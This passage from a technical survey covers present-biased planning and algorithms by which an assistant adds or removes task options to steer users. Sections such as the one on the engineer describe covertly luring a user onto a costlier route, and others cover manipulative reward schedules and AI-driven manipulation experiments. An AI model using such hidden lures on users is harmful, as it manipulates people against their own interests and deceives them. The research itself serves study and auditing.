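| Add a–b | s–b–f–t | 22 |
| Remove b–f | s–a–d–t | 26 |
| Remove b–f and add a–b | s–a–b–e–t | 31 |

Without help, he perceives the prompt-only route as 10 + ½ · 12 = 16, the lowest of the four, and he stays on it. If the team lead removes b–f, he perceives the thorough routes as 20 and s–a–d–t as exactly 18, so he follows s–a–d–t to the end.

The link from a to b changes what he does when he reaches a. Continuing with his plan seems to cost 8 + ½ · 8 = 12, while crossing to b and doing the evaluation seems to cost 1 + ½ · (10 + 10) = 11, so he crosses. From b the only way forward is the evaluation, which now seems to cost 15, and he goes on to finish.

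At the start, he would have perceived the effort of this final route as 10 + ½ · (1 + 10 + 10) = 20.5, and he would have refused it. Instead, he switches to it partway through another plan, which raises his total effort from 22 to 31 and reduces his net benefit from 14 to 5.

Every route that uses the added link takes more effort than the same route without the detour through a. The link only gives the engineer an easy first step away from his plan. Removals alone could not have achieved this. At b, he always prefers a step of 2 to a step of 10, so the team lead has to break the route through f. Once she has done so, going straight to b seems to him to take an effort of 20, and he won't do it.

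The trick works only for β from 1/2 up to 7/12, or about 0.58. Below that range he never starts on s–a–d–t, and above it he sticks to that path once he starts. Between 7/12 and 5/8, no combination of edits gets the evaluation done. If his β is at least 5/8, the team lead doesn't need a trick. She can remove s–a and f–t, leaving only s–b–e–t, which he accepts and finishes with a total of 30. She would do this at the average β for effort, 0.88.

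Even at β = 1/2, she could be open with him if she raised the reward to 40 and made the same two removals. The thorough route would then seem to him to take 20 units of effort, and the reward would seem worth 20. He would do the evaluation knowingly, spend 30 units of effort and end up 10 ahead.

### Finding the fewest edits

Every edited network is part of the network that contains all the existing options and all the possible additions, which Belova and colleagues write as G + A. The assistant is in effect choosing which of these options the user will see. Keeping an existing option or leaving out a new one is free, while removing an existing option or including a new one counts as an edit. (An auditor can use the same view. The quick test for actions that seem to take too much effort still works if the auditor first makes every option in A visible.)

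The engineer's G + A has eleven options, so a computer can simulate him on all 2,048 subsets. The main algorithm of Belova and colleagues is meant for larger networks. It guesses the remaining distance from each point after the edits, instead of guessing which options to keep. In the engineer's case, a correct guess is 26 from s, 16 from a, 20 from both b and c, 8 from d, and 10 from both e and f.

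With the distances fixed, the computer can check the options almost one at a time:

1. An option must go if it would make a distance shorter than the guess. The option b–f costs 2 and leads to a point 10 from the goal, which would put b only 12 from the goal instead of 20.
2. Each guessed distance needs a route that achieves it. The distance of 16 from a requires the assistant to keep a–d and d–t.
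3. At each point that the user reaches, no option that leads away from the prescribed tasks may look at least as good as the one the assistant wants. At a, crossing to b looks like 11 and the old plan like 12, so the assistant must add a–b but can leave the old plan in place.

The algorithm counts the edits each guess requires and keeps the guess with the fewest, which here is two. It accepts a set of edits only if every choice the user might make in a tie still leads through the prescribed tasks.

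Guessing every distance at once would take too long in a large network. The algorithm avoids this if the network is close to being a tree. Treewidth measures how close it is. To find the treewidth, one puts the network's points into overlapping groups, called bags, and arranges the bags in a tree. Any two points with an option between them must share a bag, and the bags that contain any given point must form a connected part of the tree. The width of an arrangement is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the treewidth is the smallest width of any arrangement.

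A tree has treewidth 1 and a single cycle has treewidth 2. If q points are all linked to each other, the treewidth is q − 1. The network of Alice, the PhD student, has treewidth 2, because the bags {s, a}, {a, d, t}, {d, e, t}, {a, b, t} and {b, c, t} satisfy the rules and none has more than three points. The engineer's network has treewidth 3.

A bag separates the network as the single point between two clusters of shortcuts did earlier. Once the computer has fixed its guesses for the points in one bag, the parts of the network on either side no longer affect each other, so it can work on them separately.

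The running time is

|L|^O(tw) · m^O(1),

where tw is the treewidth of G + A and m is its number of options. L is the set of different totals that a route from any point to the goal can have, and |L| is the size of that set. The engineer's network has 13 such totals, from 0 at the goal to 31 for the route he ends up taking. O(tw) stands for at most a constant times the treewidth, and O(1) for a constant.

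These constants can make the algorithm slower than trying every subset on a small network. The algorithm records up to three totals for each point in a bag, namely the remaining distance and two that describe the user's next step. For a bag that contains the goal and three other points, that can mean 13⁹ combinations, or about ten billion, so the engineer would finish much sooner by trying all 2,048 subsets. The algorithm is faster only on larger networks. If the treewidth and the number of totals stay the same, doubling the number of options multiplies the algorithm's work by a constant but squares the number of subsets.

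The number of totals depends partly on how finely the assistant measures effort. If no route has more than eight steps and every step takes a whole number of hours up to 10, there are at most 81 totals. Coarser rounding would reduce the number, but a small rounding error can change the predicted route, as it did for Alice.

The algorithm handles repeated postponement better than the methods for removals alone, whose guarantees weakened with every extra chance to delay. Repeated postponement forms a fan, which has treewidth 2 however many spokes it has. If a user can postpone the 8-unit job every day for a year, the possible totals are 0, 8, 11, 14 and so on, fewer than 370 in all. Homework that doubles every day also adds just one new total per day if waiting takes no effort.

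### Projects that run through a few points

Belova and colleagues also consider projects in which every option starts or ends at one of a small set of points, called a vertex cover. These points could be a handful of people who have to sign everything off. If the cover has three points, no route has more than five steps, because a route can never visit two points outside the cover in a row.

The method for this case guesses the user's route and the shortest route to the goal from each important point. The assistant must then break every detour that would be shorter than a guessed shortest route or would tempt the user off the guessed route. To break a detour through an unimportant point v, it must remove the option leading into v, the option leading out, or both.

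This resembles the party host's problem, with pairs of options in place of pairs of guests who have quarrelled. That problem is NP-hard with three groups of guests, but a standard matching method solves it quickly when there are two groups and guests have quarrelled only with members of the other group. The options into v and the options out of v are two such groups, so the computer can deal with each unimportant point separately.

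The running time is m^O(vc²), where vc is the size of the smallest vertex cover. This is polynomial in m when vc is fixed, but the exponent rises quickly with the number of sign-off points.

### Why a simple network can still be hard

A network with few points may still offer many ways to do the same step. For instance, a trip has only a few stages, but a booking site may list hundreds of flights or hotels for each. Belova and colleagues prove that T-path editing is W[1]-hard when parameterized by the number of points if the network can include such parallel options.

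The proof uses the puzzle about sums again, but without adding any options. Each group of numbers becomes a stage with parallel options. From the start, the user can go to a or c for free. From c, finishing costs 13.5 when the target is 12. From a, the user can either move to b for free and then do the prescribed task, which costs 15, or take a step that costs 1 and then go through the stages. The assistant can change the lowest-cost route through the stages by removing options from them. The following table shows what happens when β = 0.3.

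| Cheapest way through the stages | Perceived cost at the start | Perceived cost at a | What the user does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Via a 3.6, via c 4.05 | Prescribed task 4.5, stages 4.3 | Goes through the stages |
| 12 | Via a 3.9, via c 4.05 | Prescribed task 4.5, stages 4.6 | Does the prescribed task |
| 13 | Via a 4.2, via c 4.05 | – | Goes via c |

The stages lure the user only when the lowest total through them is exactly 12. With the groups 5, 6, 8 and 5, 7, 9, the lowest total is 10 at first, and removing the 5 from the second group raises it to 12. The proof also puts so many copies of the options through c in the network that the assistant can't remove them all.

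This network has only k + 5 points for k groups. Belova and colleagues set β slightly above 1/4, but the problem remains with milder bias. If the step into the stages takes 8 units of effort, the prescribed task 21 and the way through c 20.5, the same three outcomes follow at β = 0.88.

Adding a midpoint to each parallel option gives a network with no parallel options and treewidth 2, so T-path editing is NP-hard even at that treewidth. At treewidth 1 the problem is trivial, because a tree has only one route from the start to the goal.

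This doesn't contradict the main algorithm, because these networks can have an enormous number of totals. The sum puzzle is hard only if the numbers have many digits. If an assistant measures ten stages in whole minutes, with at most an hour for each, there are only about 600 totals, and the main algorithm is still fast at treewidth 2. Instances with few totals and small treewidth are easy, so the hard networks for removals alone, which had small costs and therefore few totals, must have had large treewidth.

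However, treewidth probably has to stay in the exponent. Belova and colleagues showed in 2024 that the version with removals alone is W[1]-hard for pathwidth, a related measure that is never smaller than treewidth. They leave open whether a method with running time f(tw) · m^g(p) exists, where tw is the treewidth and p is the number of steps on the longest route. In such a method, the power of m would depend only on p.

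### Are real task graphs simple?

The usefulness of these methods depends on how real projects are structured. Belova and colleagues argue that treewidth is often small because people design plans in layers or hierarchies, and that vertex covers are often small because dependencies run through a few bottlenecks. They did not measure any task graphs themselves, and the sources they cite give the claim little support.

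By contrast, Maniu, Senellart and Jog (2019), in *An Experimental Study of the Treewidth of Real-World Graph Data (Extended Version)*, estimated the treewidth of 25 networks from eight domains, including roads, social networks and family trees. They concluded that it is generally too large for algorithms of this kind. Treewidth was large even for hierarchies. A royal family tree with 3,007 points has a treewidth between 11 and 24, partly because cousins married each other. But none of the 25 networks is a task graph, and all have thousands or millions of points, so these results don't refute the claim about a tax return either.

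*Course-Prerequisite Networks for Analyzing and Understanding Academic Curricula* (Stavrinides and Zuev, 2022) maps the courses at the California Institute of Technology, with an arrow from each course to those that require it. The largest connected part has 436 courses and 747 arrows. There are some bottlenecks, as the claim would predict: 32 courses require differential equations, and the twelve most-required courses account for about a third of the arrows.

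But the map isn't simple by the measures above. It has 747 − 436 + 1 = 312 independent cycles. Only seven courses have 20 or more arrows, and they have 175 between them, so a vertex cover needs at least 31 more courses to cover the remaining arrows. The total of at least 38 is far too many for a method whose exponent grows with the square of the cover's size. Stavrinides and Zuev did not calculate the treewidth.

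A larger problem is that the points of a course map are courses, whereas the points of a task graph are states of progress, which here means the sets of courses a student has completed. Stavrinides and Zuev illustrate their method with six courses: X requires A and B, Y requires B and C, and Z stands alone. This map has treewidth 1. But a student who takes one course at a time can be in any of 26 states, and the network of those states has treewidth at least 4.

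Removing prerequisites simplifies the map but complicates the task graph. Ten courses with no prerequisites have no arrows on the map, but their task graph has 1,024 states, each with ten neighbours. Maniu and colleagues explain that a graph's treewidth is at least the smallest number of links at any point, so here it is at least 10. The same is true of ten errands that someone can run in any order.

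The claim is more plausible if the task graph contains only the plans that a person seriously considers. Few people compare all 3,628,800 orders for ten errands, and an assistant that suggests three plans may create a small graph even for a complicated job. The graph's structure may not matter much then, since 25 options have only about 34 million subsets and a computer can try them all.

Adding options could make the network less simple, because the theorems measure treewidth in G + A. A short list of extra options raises the treewidth only a little. But if the assistant can propose a way to get from any point to any later point, a network of 20 points has a link between every pair, and its treewidth is 19. A conversational assistant may not have a fixed list A.

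To test the claim, researchers could record real projects, such as tax returns, degree plans and account cancellations, as networks of states. They would need the options that people considered, estimates of the effort each one takes, and the options that an assistant could plausibly have added. They could then calculate upper and lower bounds on treewidth, since exact values are infeasible to compute beyond a few dozen points, and count the totals at the precision of the effort estimates. The Caltech data are public, so converting one degree programme from courses into states would be an easy place to start.

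## When the user's bias is uncertain, changing or foreseen

Bob gets Alice, the PhD student, to do the project d–t by removing the option d–e. That prediction assumed her β was exactly 1/3. With the reward still at 24, she starts only if β is at least 1/3 and turns towards d only if β is below 1/2, since the removal changes neither condition. At d, she carries on if 6 ≤ 24β, that is, if β is at least 1/4.

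So the removal brings about d–t only for β from 1/3 to just under 1/2, a range below all the pooled estimates. Outside that range, the removal doesn't change what she does.

Bob could instead remove a–b, which works for any β above 3/7, or remove both options, which works for any β from 6/17 (about 0.35) up. But no set of removals works for the whole range from 1/3 to 1. If β is close to 1/3, Alice starts only if the route through b and c is available, but if β is above 1/2, she follows that route whenever it is available. If the degree were worth 25 to her, removing both options would work for every β from 1/3 up, so Bob needs one extra unit of reward when he doesn't know her β.

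### When only a range is known

*The Price of Uncertainty in Present-Biased Planning* (Albers and Kraft, 2017) measures this extra cost in the general case, where the designer knows only that β lies in some set B. The designer uses penalty fees instead of removing options.

In their example, two runners have two weeks to train for a race. Light training takes 1 unit of effort in either week, and hard training takes 3 in the first week and 9 in the second. The race then takes 13 after two light weeks, 1 after two hard weeks and 16 after one of each. Finishing is worth 27. One runner has a β of 0.49 and the other 0.51.

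The first runner perceives the effort of two light weeks as 1 + 0.49 · 14 = 7.86 and of two hard ones as 3 + 0.49 · 10 = 7.90, so this runner trains lightly throughout and finishes with a total effort of 15. The second perceives them as 8.14 and 8.10 and starts with hard training. A week later, another hard week seems to take an effort of 9.51 and a light one 9.16, so this runner switches to light training. The race then takes an effort of 16, which exceeds the perceived reward of 13.77, and the runner drops out. The runner who drops out is the less biased one, so it isn't safe for an assistant to assume that a user is more biased than they are.

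A fee of half a unit on the switch solves the problem. The second runner sticks to hard training and finishes with a total effort of 13. The first runner never considers switching, with or without the fee, so neither runner pays it.

Albers and Kraft define the price of uncertainty as a ratio. The numerator is the smallest reward for which a single set of fees gets the user to the goal whatever their β in B. The denominator is the smallest reward that is enough for the most demanding β in B when the designer knows β and can tailor the fees to it. For the runners the ratio is 1, because one set of fees makes a reward of about 19.4 enough for both, and the more biased runner needs that much even with tailored fees.

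They prove that the price of uncertainty is never above 2, whatever the network and whatever the set B. The proof constructs the fees:

1. Take b, the lowest β in B. Find the route on which the largest perceived cost is as small as possible for a user with that β, and call this cost α. Such a user needs a reward of at least α/b, since fees can only raise costs.
2. Find the cheapest route to the goal from every point. Put a prohibitive fee on every option that lies neither on the main route nor on one of these.
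3. Wherever a cheapest route leaves the main route, charge a fee at the exit equal to the largest single cost on the detour.

For example, if the detour has steps of 1 and then 5, the fee at the exit is 5. A user who accepts the exit at a cost of 6, with more work to follow, will also take the step of 5 later. Each fee equals a cost already in the detour, so the fees at most double the cost of any lowest-cost route. A reward of 2α/b is therefore enough for a user with β = b. It is also enough for every higher β, because a less biased user needs less reward to take the same step.

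The construction uses only the lowest β in B, so an assistant only needs to know the most biased the user could be. It is also fast, while no fast method for choosing removals can come within a constant factor of the smallest reward unless P = NP.

Uncertainty about the user's bias raises the required reward in some networks, because a shortcut that gets one user to start can lead another to give up. One network that Albers and Kraft construct has a first step of 2, followed by either 27 steps of 1 or a shortcut with steps of 4 and 18. A user with β = 1/4 starts because of the shortcut, then prefers the small steps, and finishes for a reward of 30. A user with β = 1/2 would take the shortcut and give up before the step of 18, unless a fee of slightly more than 1 on the shortcut keeps them off it. That fee makes the shortcut less attractive to the first user, who then needs a reward of just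 over 31. In more extreme versions, the ratio between the two rewards approaches 1.1, so the worst-case ratio lies somewhere between 1.1 and 2.

The bound of 2 adds little for users with a mild bias, because leaving only the least-effort route works for every β of at least b, with a reward at most 1/b times the minimum. If b is 0.75, the reward is at most 1.33 times the minimum, and there are no fees to calculate. The bound of 2 also limits only the reward that gets the user to the goal, not the effort they spend or the fees they pay on the way, and it doesn't cover prescribed tasks.

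Albers and Kraft also show how to check a finished design. Even if B contains infinitely many values, a computer has to simulate the user for at most one value of β per arrow. The values of β for which a user would choose a given arrow form one unbroken range, and if any user who takes that arrow quits, so does one at the bottom of the range. Confirming that everyone with a β between 1/3 and 1 would finish Alice's degree therefore takes at most eight simulations.

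### A bias that changes along the way

A user may also be more biased on some days than on others. Albers and Kraft let β change arbitrarily within B from one step to the next, and find that the corresponding ratio, the price of variability, is at most 1 + max B / min B. The same kind of fees work, but the fee at each exit has to be max B / min B times as large, in case the user becomes more biased during the detour.

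Unlike the price of uncertainty, this ratio has no fixed ceiling. Suppose a project consists of 112 steps that each take 1 unit of effort, and at each of the first 101 points the user can instead take a two-step shortcut that requires 2 units and then 10. A reward of 22 is enough for a user whose β is always 0.1, who keeps taking single steps while planning to use the next shortcut. It is also enough for an unbiased user, who takes a shortcut at once. But a user who switches between the two may enter a shortcut on an unbiased day and face the 10-unit step on a biased one, when it takes a reward of 100 to keep them going. The designer can use fees to keep them out of the shortcuts, but then the whole project looks like 112 units of effort on an unbiased day. Either way, the designer needs a reward of at least 100.

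The upper bound again matters mainly for strong biases. If β varies between 0.5 and 0.9, the formula gives a factor of 2.8, but the assistant can keep the factor to 2 by leaving the user only the cheapest route.

Albers and Kraft show that no fast method can find fees within a constant factor of the best when β changes, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. But the problem becomes easy if the user is sometimes completely unbiased. Such a user may start following an optimal route at any moment, so every point they could reach must have a route to the goal that is acceptable even at the lowest β. A computer can find those points by working backwards from the goal.

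Arbitrary change is a pessimistic assumption. Gravin and colleagues instead drew β afresh at each step from a fixed distribution, and this random variation can protect the user. In the example of the 8-unit job that the user can postpone five times for 3 units each, a user with a constant β of 0.6 postpones every time, for a total of 23 units. If β is instead 0.5 or 0.7 with equal probability at each step, the user does the job the first time β is 0.7, and the total averages 10.9 units, even though the average β is still 0.6.

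Whether this protection is enough depends on how often the bad days come. According to Dementiev and colleagues' summary, Gravin and colleagues found conditions on the distribution under which the worst-case cost ratio is exponential, and others under which it is constant. In the homework example, where the effort doubles daily, the student waits whenever β is below 1/2. If that happens on 40 percent of days, the average effort never exceeds 3 units, however distant the deadline. If it happens on 60 percent of days, the average is about 17 units when ten delays are possible, and it grows with each additional one.

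Dementiev and colleagues proposed a different source of randomness, in which β stays fixed and a coin toss decides only between plans with exactly equal perceived costs. With d–e removed and β = 1/2, both of Alice's options at a seem to cost 4, so a fair coin would send her to d–t half the time. She would always go there at β = 0.49 and never at β = 0.51, so the coin affects her choice only when β is exactly 1/2. Someone whose sense of effort varies slightly from day to day is closer to the user with a changing β.

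### Users who foresee their bias

A sophisticated user plans around the choices they will really make. At a point u, they take the action with the lowest

c(u, v) + β · C(v),

where C(v) is the true cost of the route they will in fact follow from v. A computer can find every C(v) by working backwards from the goal.

With the 8-unit job and β = 1/2, the user knows they will finish if they reach the deadline. At the last chance to postpone, another delay would seem to take 3 + ½ · 8 = 7, so they would postpone and spend 11 in total from there. One chance earlier, a delay would seem to take 3 + ½ · 11 = 8.5, so they would finish at once. These two choices alternate back to the start, where the user postpones once and then finishes, spending 11 units compared with 23 for the naive user.

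Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016), in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, prove that a sophisticated user who has to reach the goal never spends more than 1/β times the minimum, however large the network. The proof works backwards. Suppose the claim holds from every later point, and let o be the next point on the cheapest route from u. The user chose v, so

c(u, v) + β · C(v) ≤ c(u, o) + β · C(o).

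By assumption, β · C(o) is at most the remaining distance from o, so the right-hand side is at most the remaining distance from u. The left-hand side is at least β times what the user will spend. Dividing by β gives the claim for u.

This guarantee depends on the user not underestimating their bias. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a user who overestimates their bias, believing β to be β̂, still spends at most 1/β̂ times the minimum. A user who underestimates it can waste an amount that grows exponentially, as a naive user can.

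A small error in a student's estimate of their own present bias can cause a long delay. Suppose homework takes 1 unit of effort on the first day and grows by a factor of 2.3 each day. The student's β is 0.4, but the student believes it is 0.45. Waiting a day seems to take 0.4 · 2.3 = 0.92 times as much effort as starting now, so the student waits. The student is confident of starting tomorrow, because with a β of 0.45, waiting another day would seem to take 1.035 times as much effort. But the next day the true β is still 0.4, and the student waits again. After ten delays, the homework takes more than 4,000 units. A student who knew the true value would have done it on the first day, and so would one who believed it was 0.35. Kleinberg and colleagues cite evidence that most people underestimate their present bias.

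Foreseeing only some of one's future delays may not help either. If homework takes 1 unit of effort today and grows by half each day, a student with β = 0.4 who correctly predicts tomorrow's delay, but expects to start the day after, perceives the later effort as 0.4 · 2.25 = 0.9 and waits every day. In *Present bias in partially sophisticated and assisted agents*, Meyer, Pomplun and Schill (2022) point out that earlier work had considered only users who are unaware of their bias and users who foresee its effects on the entire task. They draw on the psychology of working memory to study users between these extremes, including assisted users.

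A user who fully foresees their own bias can end up worse off than a naive one. In the tax example with a reward of 32, the naive user finishes by the late crunch and gains the equivalent of 6 hours. A sophisticated user knows that sorting the papers will lead to rough totals, so starting that way seems to take 8 + ½ · 18 = 17 hours, and the long start seems to take 18. Both exceed 16, which is how much the reward seems to be worth at the outset (½ · 32), so this user never begins. If the assistant removes rough totals, the even pace seems to take exactly 16 hours, and the user finishes in 24. The assistant can remove the option openly, because a user who understands the problem has reason to ask for this.

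### Harder to steer, or differently?

A sophisticated user never starts a project and then gives up. Kleinberg and colleagues show that if such a user follows a route when other options are available, they would also follow it if it were the only one, because they judged it by the effort that actually remained. A minimal motivating subgraph is therefore always a single path. For a given reward, a computer can find one in time proportional to the size of the network, whereas the problem is NP-complete for a naive user.

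An assistant with no limit on removals thus has less power over a sophisticated user. It can get a naive user with the same β to follow any route that a sophisticated user would, by removing everything else. It can also get the naive user to follow some routes that the sophisticated user won't, because lures work only on the naive user. At β = 1/3 and a reward of 24, no removals will get a sophisticated Alice to do d–t.

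However, foreseeing their bias does not protect users from the assistant's omissions. A user who has never heard of a one-hour route will accept a 10.5-hour path towards a reward of 12 whether or not they foresee their bias.

With a limited budget, the same removal affects naive and sophisticated users differently. Suppose Alice's β is 1/3 and the degree is worth 25 to her. Without intervention, the naive Alice uses 17 units of effort, while the sophisticated one takes the route requiring the least effort, 12 units. If Bob removes d–e, both take d–t and use 13 units, so the removal saves the naive Alice 4 units but adds 1 for the sophisticated one. If the degree is worth 24, the sophisticated Alice foresees that she would turn off at a. The whole project then seems to take 8⅓ units, more than the perceived reward of 8, so she never starts.

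The option d–e was never part of the sophisticated Alice's plan, but removing it changed her behaviour. The perceived cost of turning towards d fell from 4⅓ to 3 because she no longer expected to be tempted by e. The fast search for small budgets and the auditor's quick tests both rely on the assumption that removing an option outside the user's plan cannot change her behaviour, so neither is safe to use on a sophisticated user.

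A larger reward can also stop a user from starting. In an example from Kleinberg and colleagues, a user with β = 1/2 must first take a step requiring 3 units of effort. They can then finish with a step of 3, or delay with no immediate effort and finish with a step of 5. For a reward of 9, they finish with a total effort of 6, because they know they would never do the step of 5 and so are not tempted to delay. For a reward of 10, they would do that step, so they foresee the delay, decide the project takes too much effort and refuse to start. For a reward of 11, they start, delay and finish with a total effort of 8. An assistant that made the goal more attractive could therefore deter this user, unless it also removed the option to delay.

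β is no more predictable in its effects. Kleinberg and colleagues give a network in which sophisticated users with β = 1 and β = 0.1 follow one route and a user with β = 1/2 follows another. A naive user never returns to an arrow in this way as β changes.

### Commitment devices

A commitment device is a restriction a person places on their own future choices, such as a savings account that makes withdrawals difficult. Sophisticated users need commitment devices most when they are collecting gains, where foresight can do more harm than naivety. Suppose a voucher is worth 1 today and grows by 90 percent a day for ten days, and the user has β = 1/2. On the ninth day, they would rather cash it for 323 than wait for 613, which they would value at only about 307. A sophisticated user foresees this, so they would cash it on the eighth day instead, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier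 day back to today, when they take 1. A naive user keeps waiting for the full amount until the ninth day and gets 323.

Kleinberg and colleagues compare three devices, each of which works for the voucher:

- **Paying now for a larger reward later.** If the user pays about 33 today to add the same amount to the final value, waiting on the ninth day becomes worthwhile, and so does waiting on every earlier day. In some other networks this device leaves an exponential loss.
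- **Adding a bypass.** The user locks the voucher until the last day, in effect by adding a direct link from the start to that point. In any network with n points, links of this kind can secure at least β/n of the best possible total.
- **Deleting options.** If the user deletes the option to cash the voucher on the ninth day, they wait until the tenth. For any k above 2, and n above 1/β, deleting at most a fraction 2/k of the options can secure at least 1/nᵏ of the best total.

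The last guarantee is weak in small networks. With 20 points and k = 4, the user may have to delete half the options to be sure of 1/160,000 of the best total. But in the voucher example, one deletion raises the total from 1 to 613.

An assistant could supply any of these devices on request. The edits are the same as in other kinds of curation, except that the user chooses them in advance and knows what they are for.

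### When past effort counts

In the task graph, work that the user has already done has no effect on whether they continue. Many people do let it count, which is known as sunk-cost bias. Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2017), in *Planning with Multiple Biases*, combine it with present bias by making it painful to quit. Someone who quits after spending x feels a loss of λx, where λ measures the strength of the bias. In the terms used for the task graph, the user carries on as long as the perceived cost is at most

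β · (r + λx),

so every unit already spent works like λ units of extra reward.

Their example is a yoga class worth 19 that takes 10 units of effort. A basic membership costs 1 at the start and 2 more at the class, and a deluxe membership costs 4 at the start and nothing later. With β = 1/2 and λ = 1/2, a user who is naive about both biases buys the basic membership because its fees and effort seem to total 1 + ½ · 12 = 7, compared with 4 + ½ · 10 = 9 for the deluxe one. When the class comes, the remaining fee and effort total 12, which is above the limit of ½ · (19 + 0.5) = 9.75, so the user stays at home.

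A user who foresees both biases buys the deluxe membership as a commitment device. When the class comes, the cost of 10 is below their limit of ½ · (19 + 2) = 10.5, so they go and end up 5 ahead. A user who foresees their present bias but has no sunk-cost bias would buy neither membership.

If an assistant hid the cheaper membership, the naive user would buy the deluxe one, attend the class and gain 5 instead of losing 1. From the outside, hiding it would look the same as a shop pushing its expensive option.

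Kleinberg and colleagues found that sunk-cost bias and present bias offset each other in some cases and amplify each other in others. They also proved that planning is computationally hard in general for a user who has both biases and knows it. An assistant trying to predict such a user's choices faces the same difficulty, because the next choice depends on everything the user has spent as well as where they are in the task.

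### Formulas for goals and rewards

Another line of work drops the network to get explicit formulas. *Delta Matters* (Akagi and Kurashima, 2026) models a naive user who has T periods to make a certain amount of progress and is rewarded only on reaching the goal. Making progress Δ in one period takes effort Δ^α, with α above 1, so cramming is inefficient. The paper also drops the assumption that δ = 1, but the formulas are simplest with it.

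For α = 2 and δ = 1, the user does a fraction β/(m + β) of the remaining work in each period, where m is the number of periods left afterwards. If the goal is 35 hours of exercise in four weeks, an unbiased user does 8.75 hours each week. A user with β = 1/2 does 5, 6, 8 and then 16 hours, unless they quit. They start if the reward is worth at least 350 in the same units as the costs, but they do the last 16 hours only if it is worth at least 512. With a reward of 400, they quit after 19 hours and receive nothing.

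The formula for the best attainable goal gives 30.9 hours for that reward, and the user reaches it. In this four-week example, users with a β above about 0.59 either finish or don't start. A smaller δ makes quitting halfway more likely, except for users with β = 1, who never quit halfway.

The designer may get more effort from a strongly biased user by setting a goal that the user will never reach. Over 100 days, with β = 1/2, α = 2 and δ = 1, the formulas imply that the best unreachable goal produces about 5 percent more exercise than the best reachable one, and the designer never pays the reward. Akagi and Kurashima call such rewards exploitative and find them most effective when β is small and δ is large. They warn that repeated failure can undermine people's confidence and their trust in the designer, and that the most biased users could lose the most.

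Continuous-time models lead to different advice. *A Continuous-time Tractable Model for Present-biased Agents* (Akagi, Kim and Kurashima, 2025) lets the user revise the plan at every instant. Akagi and Kurashima, comparing the models, report that under hyperbolic discounting, exploitative goals never increase progress in this version and the designer should always split the reward as finely as possible. Akagi, Kim and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to a broader class of discount functions in *A Tractable Continuous-Time Model for Designing Interventions for Time-Inconsistent Agents*. They find that, for a fixed number of stages, stages of equal length with equal rewards are best, and that adding stages always increases progress, up to a limit that does not depend on how the user discounts.

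In the four-week example, the model with separate periods leads to the opposite recommendation. One reward of 400 produces 30.9 hours, two rewards of 200 produce 30, and four of 100 produce 28.3. Akagi and Kurashima say the reason for such differences is unclear and suggest the shape of the discount function may be responsible. The length of a period may also matter. A reward at the end of the week counts as "later" and gets half its weight, however often the designer pays rewards, whereas in continuous time a reward can follow the effort as closely as the designer likes. An assistant that set exercise goals would have to know which model fits its users, and Akagi and Kurashima note that the 2025 model has not been tested empirically.

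In all these models, the user decides only how much to do, not which task to do. An assistant can use them to choose a goal or a schedule of rewards, but not to decide which options to leave off a list.

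## Testing how far curated options move real people

The task-graph model predicts that deleting one option can change a person's behavior for weeks, and that removing an option people would never have taken may keep them from starting a project. To test these predictions on people, an experimenter has to change which options are available while keeping their order, their wording and the arguments for them the same. The experimenter also needs a separate measure of each participant's β, because the effect of a deletion depends on β.

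Most researchers who have studied automated steering had other questions in mind. They changed rewards, order or arguments and left every option in place.

### Reward schedules that steer choices

*From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) announced a competition to steer people in a simple game. A player chooses between two buttons 100 times and learns after each choice whether it earned a reward. The steering algorithm decides when each button gives a reward, but it must assign exactly 25 rewards to each. The two buttons are therefore worth the same overall, and a player with no preference would press each about half the time.

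Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained an algorithm for this game in three stages:

1. They fitted a neural network to the choices of 484 people who had played the game without this adversary, so that it could predict a player's next choice.
2. A second program played against this simulated player many times and learned to allocate rewards so that the player pressed a target button as often as possible.
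3. The trained program then allocated rewards to 157 new participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market.

The participants pressed the target button on 70 percent of trials, above the 50 percent baseline but below the simulated player's 76.4 percent. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people whose data trained the network may have differed from those who took the test.

The program tended to place rewards on the target button when the player was likely to press it, and on the other button when the player was unlikely to press that one. Players could press either button throughout, but they rarely saw the other button's rewards. Dezfouli and colleagues also report success in a task about withholding responses and in a social exchange game, where one version of the program steered players towards a fair outcome.

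The competition drew more than 3,000 participants. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes the most effective entry, which was based on the idea that people like regularity. At first, the algorithm rewarded every second press of the target button, then every third, fourth and fifth. If the player tried the other button, the pattern stopped until they committed to the target again. The algorithm gave the other button its rewards mostly when the player was unlikely to press it, or in the final trials.

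The 262 people who played against two versions of this algorithm chose the target 69.8 percent of the time. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report an effect size of d = 1.16, meaning that this rate was 1.16 standard deviations above 50 percent. That implies a standard deviation across players of about 17 percentage points.

Players lost a little money by following the pattern. They collected about 25 of the 50 rewards, no more than someone pressing at random. Those who chose the target between 40 and 60 percent of the time collected 28 on average, and the rest collected 24.6. Each reward was worth one cent, so the difference was about three cents and players had little reason to resist. The result doesn't show that a similar schedule would work when the loss is large enough to notice.

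Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025), in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, concluded that quantitative models of choice steer people better than qualitative psychological principles do, yet Shani-Narkiss and colleagues won the competition with a qualitative principle. The likely explanation for this apparent contradiction is that the competition had two tracks, one for schedules fixed in advance and one for algorithms that respond to each choice. The pattern-based algorithm was in the responsive track and beat the leading fixed schedule by about 5 percentage points, so some of its advantage may come from responding to the player.

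In the later paper *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues use very small, interpretable neural networks to model how such reward schedules shift choices. They also propose a method for auditing schedules for covert steering.

An assistant that learns from its users' responses could discover similar tactics. But these experiments were not designed to measure present bias and provide almost no evidence about it. Players get feedback immediately after every press and have no long project to abandon. The task graph also assumes that users know how much effort each option takes, whereas these algorithms work by controlling what players learn.

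### Advice, personalisation and placement

Experiments with conversational assistants are closer to the case of Alice and Bob, because the participant has realistic options and the assistant has a preferred outcome. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues randomly assigned 233 participants to a neutral assistant, one with a manipulative aim, or one with the same aim and a set of established psychological strategies. The participants faced financial decisions, such as purchases, and emotional ones, such as how to resolve a conflict. The table shows how often they shifted towards a harmful option.

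| Assistant | Financial decisions | Emotional decisions |
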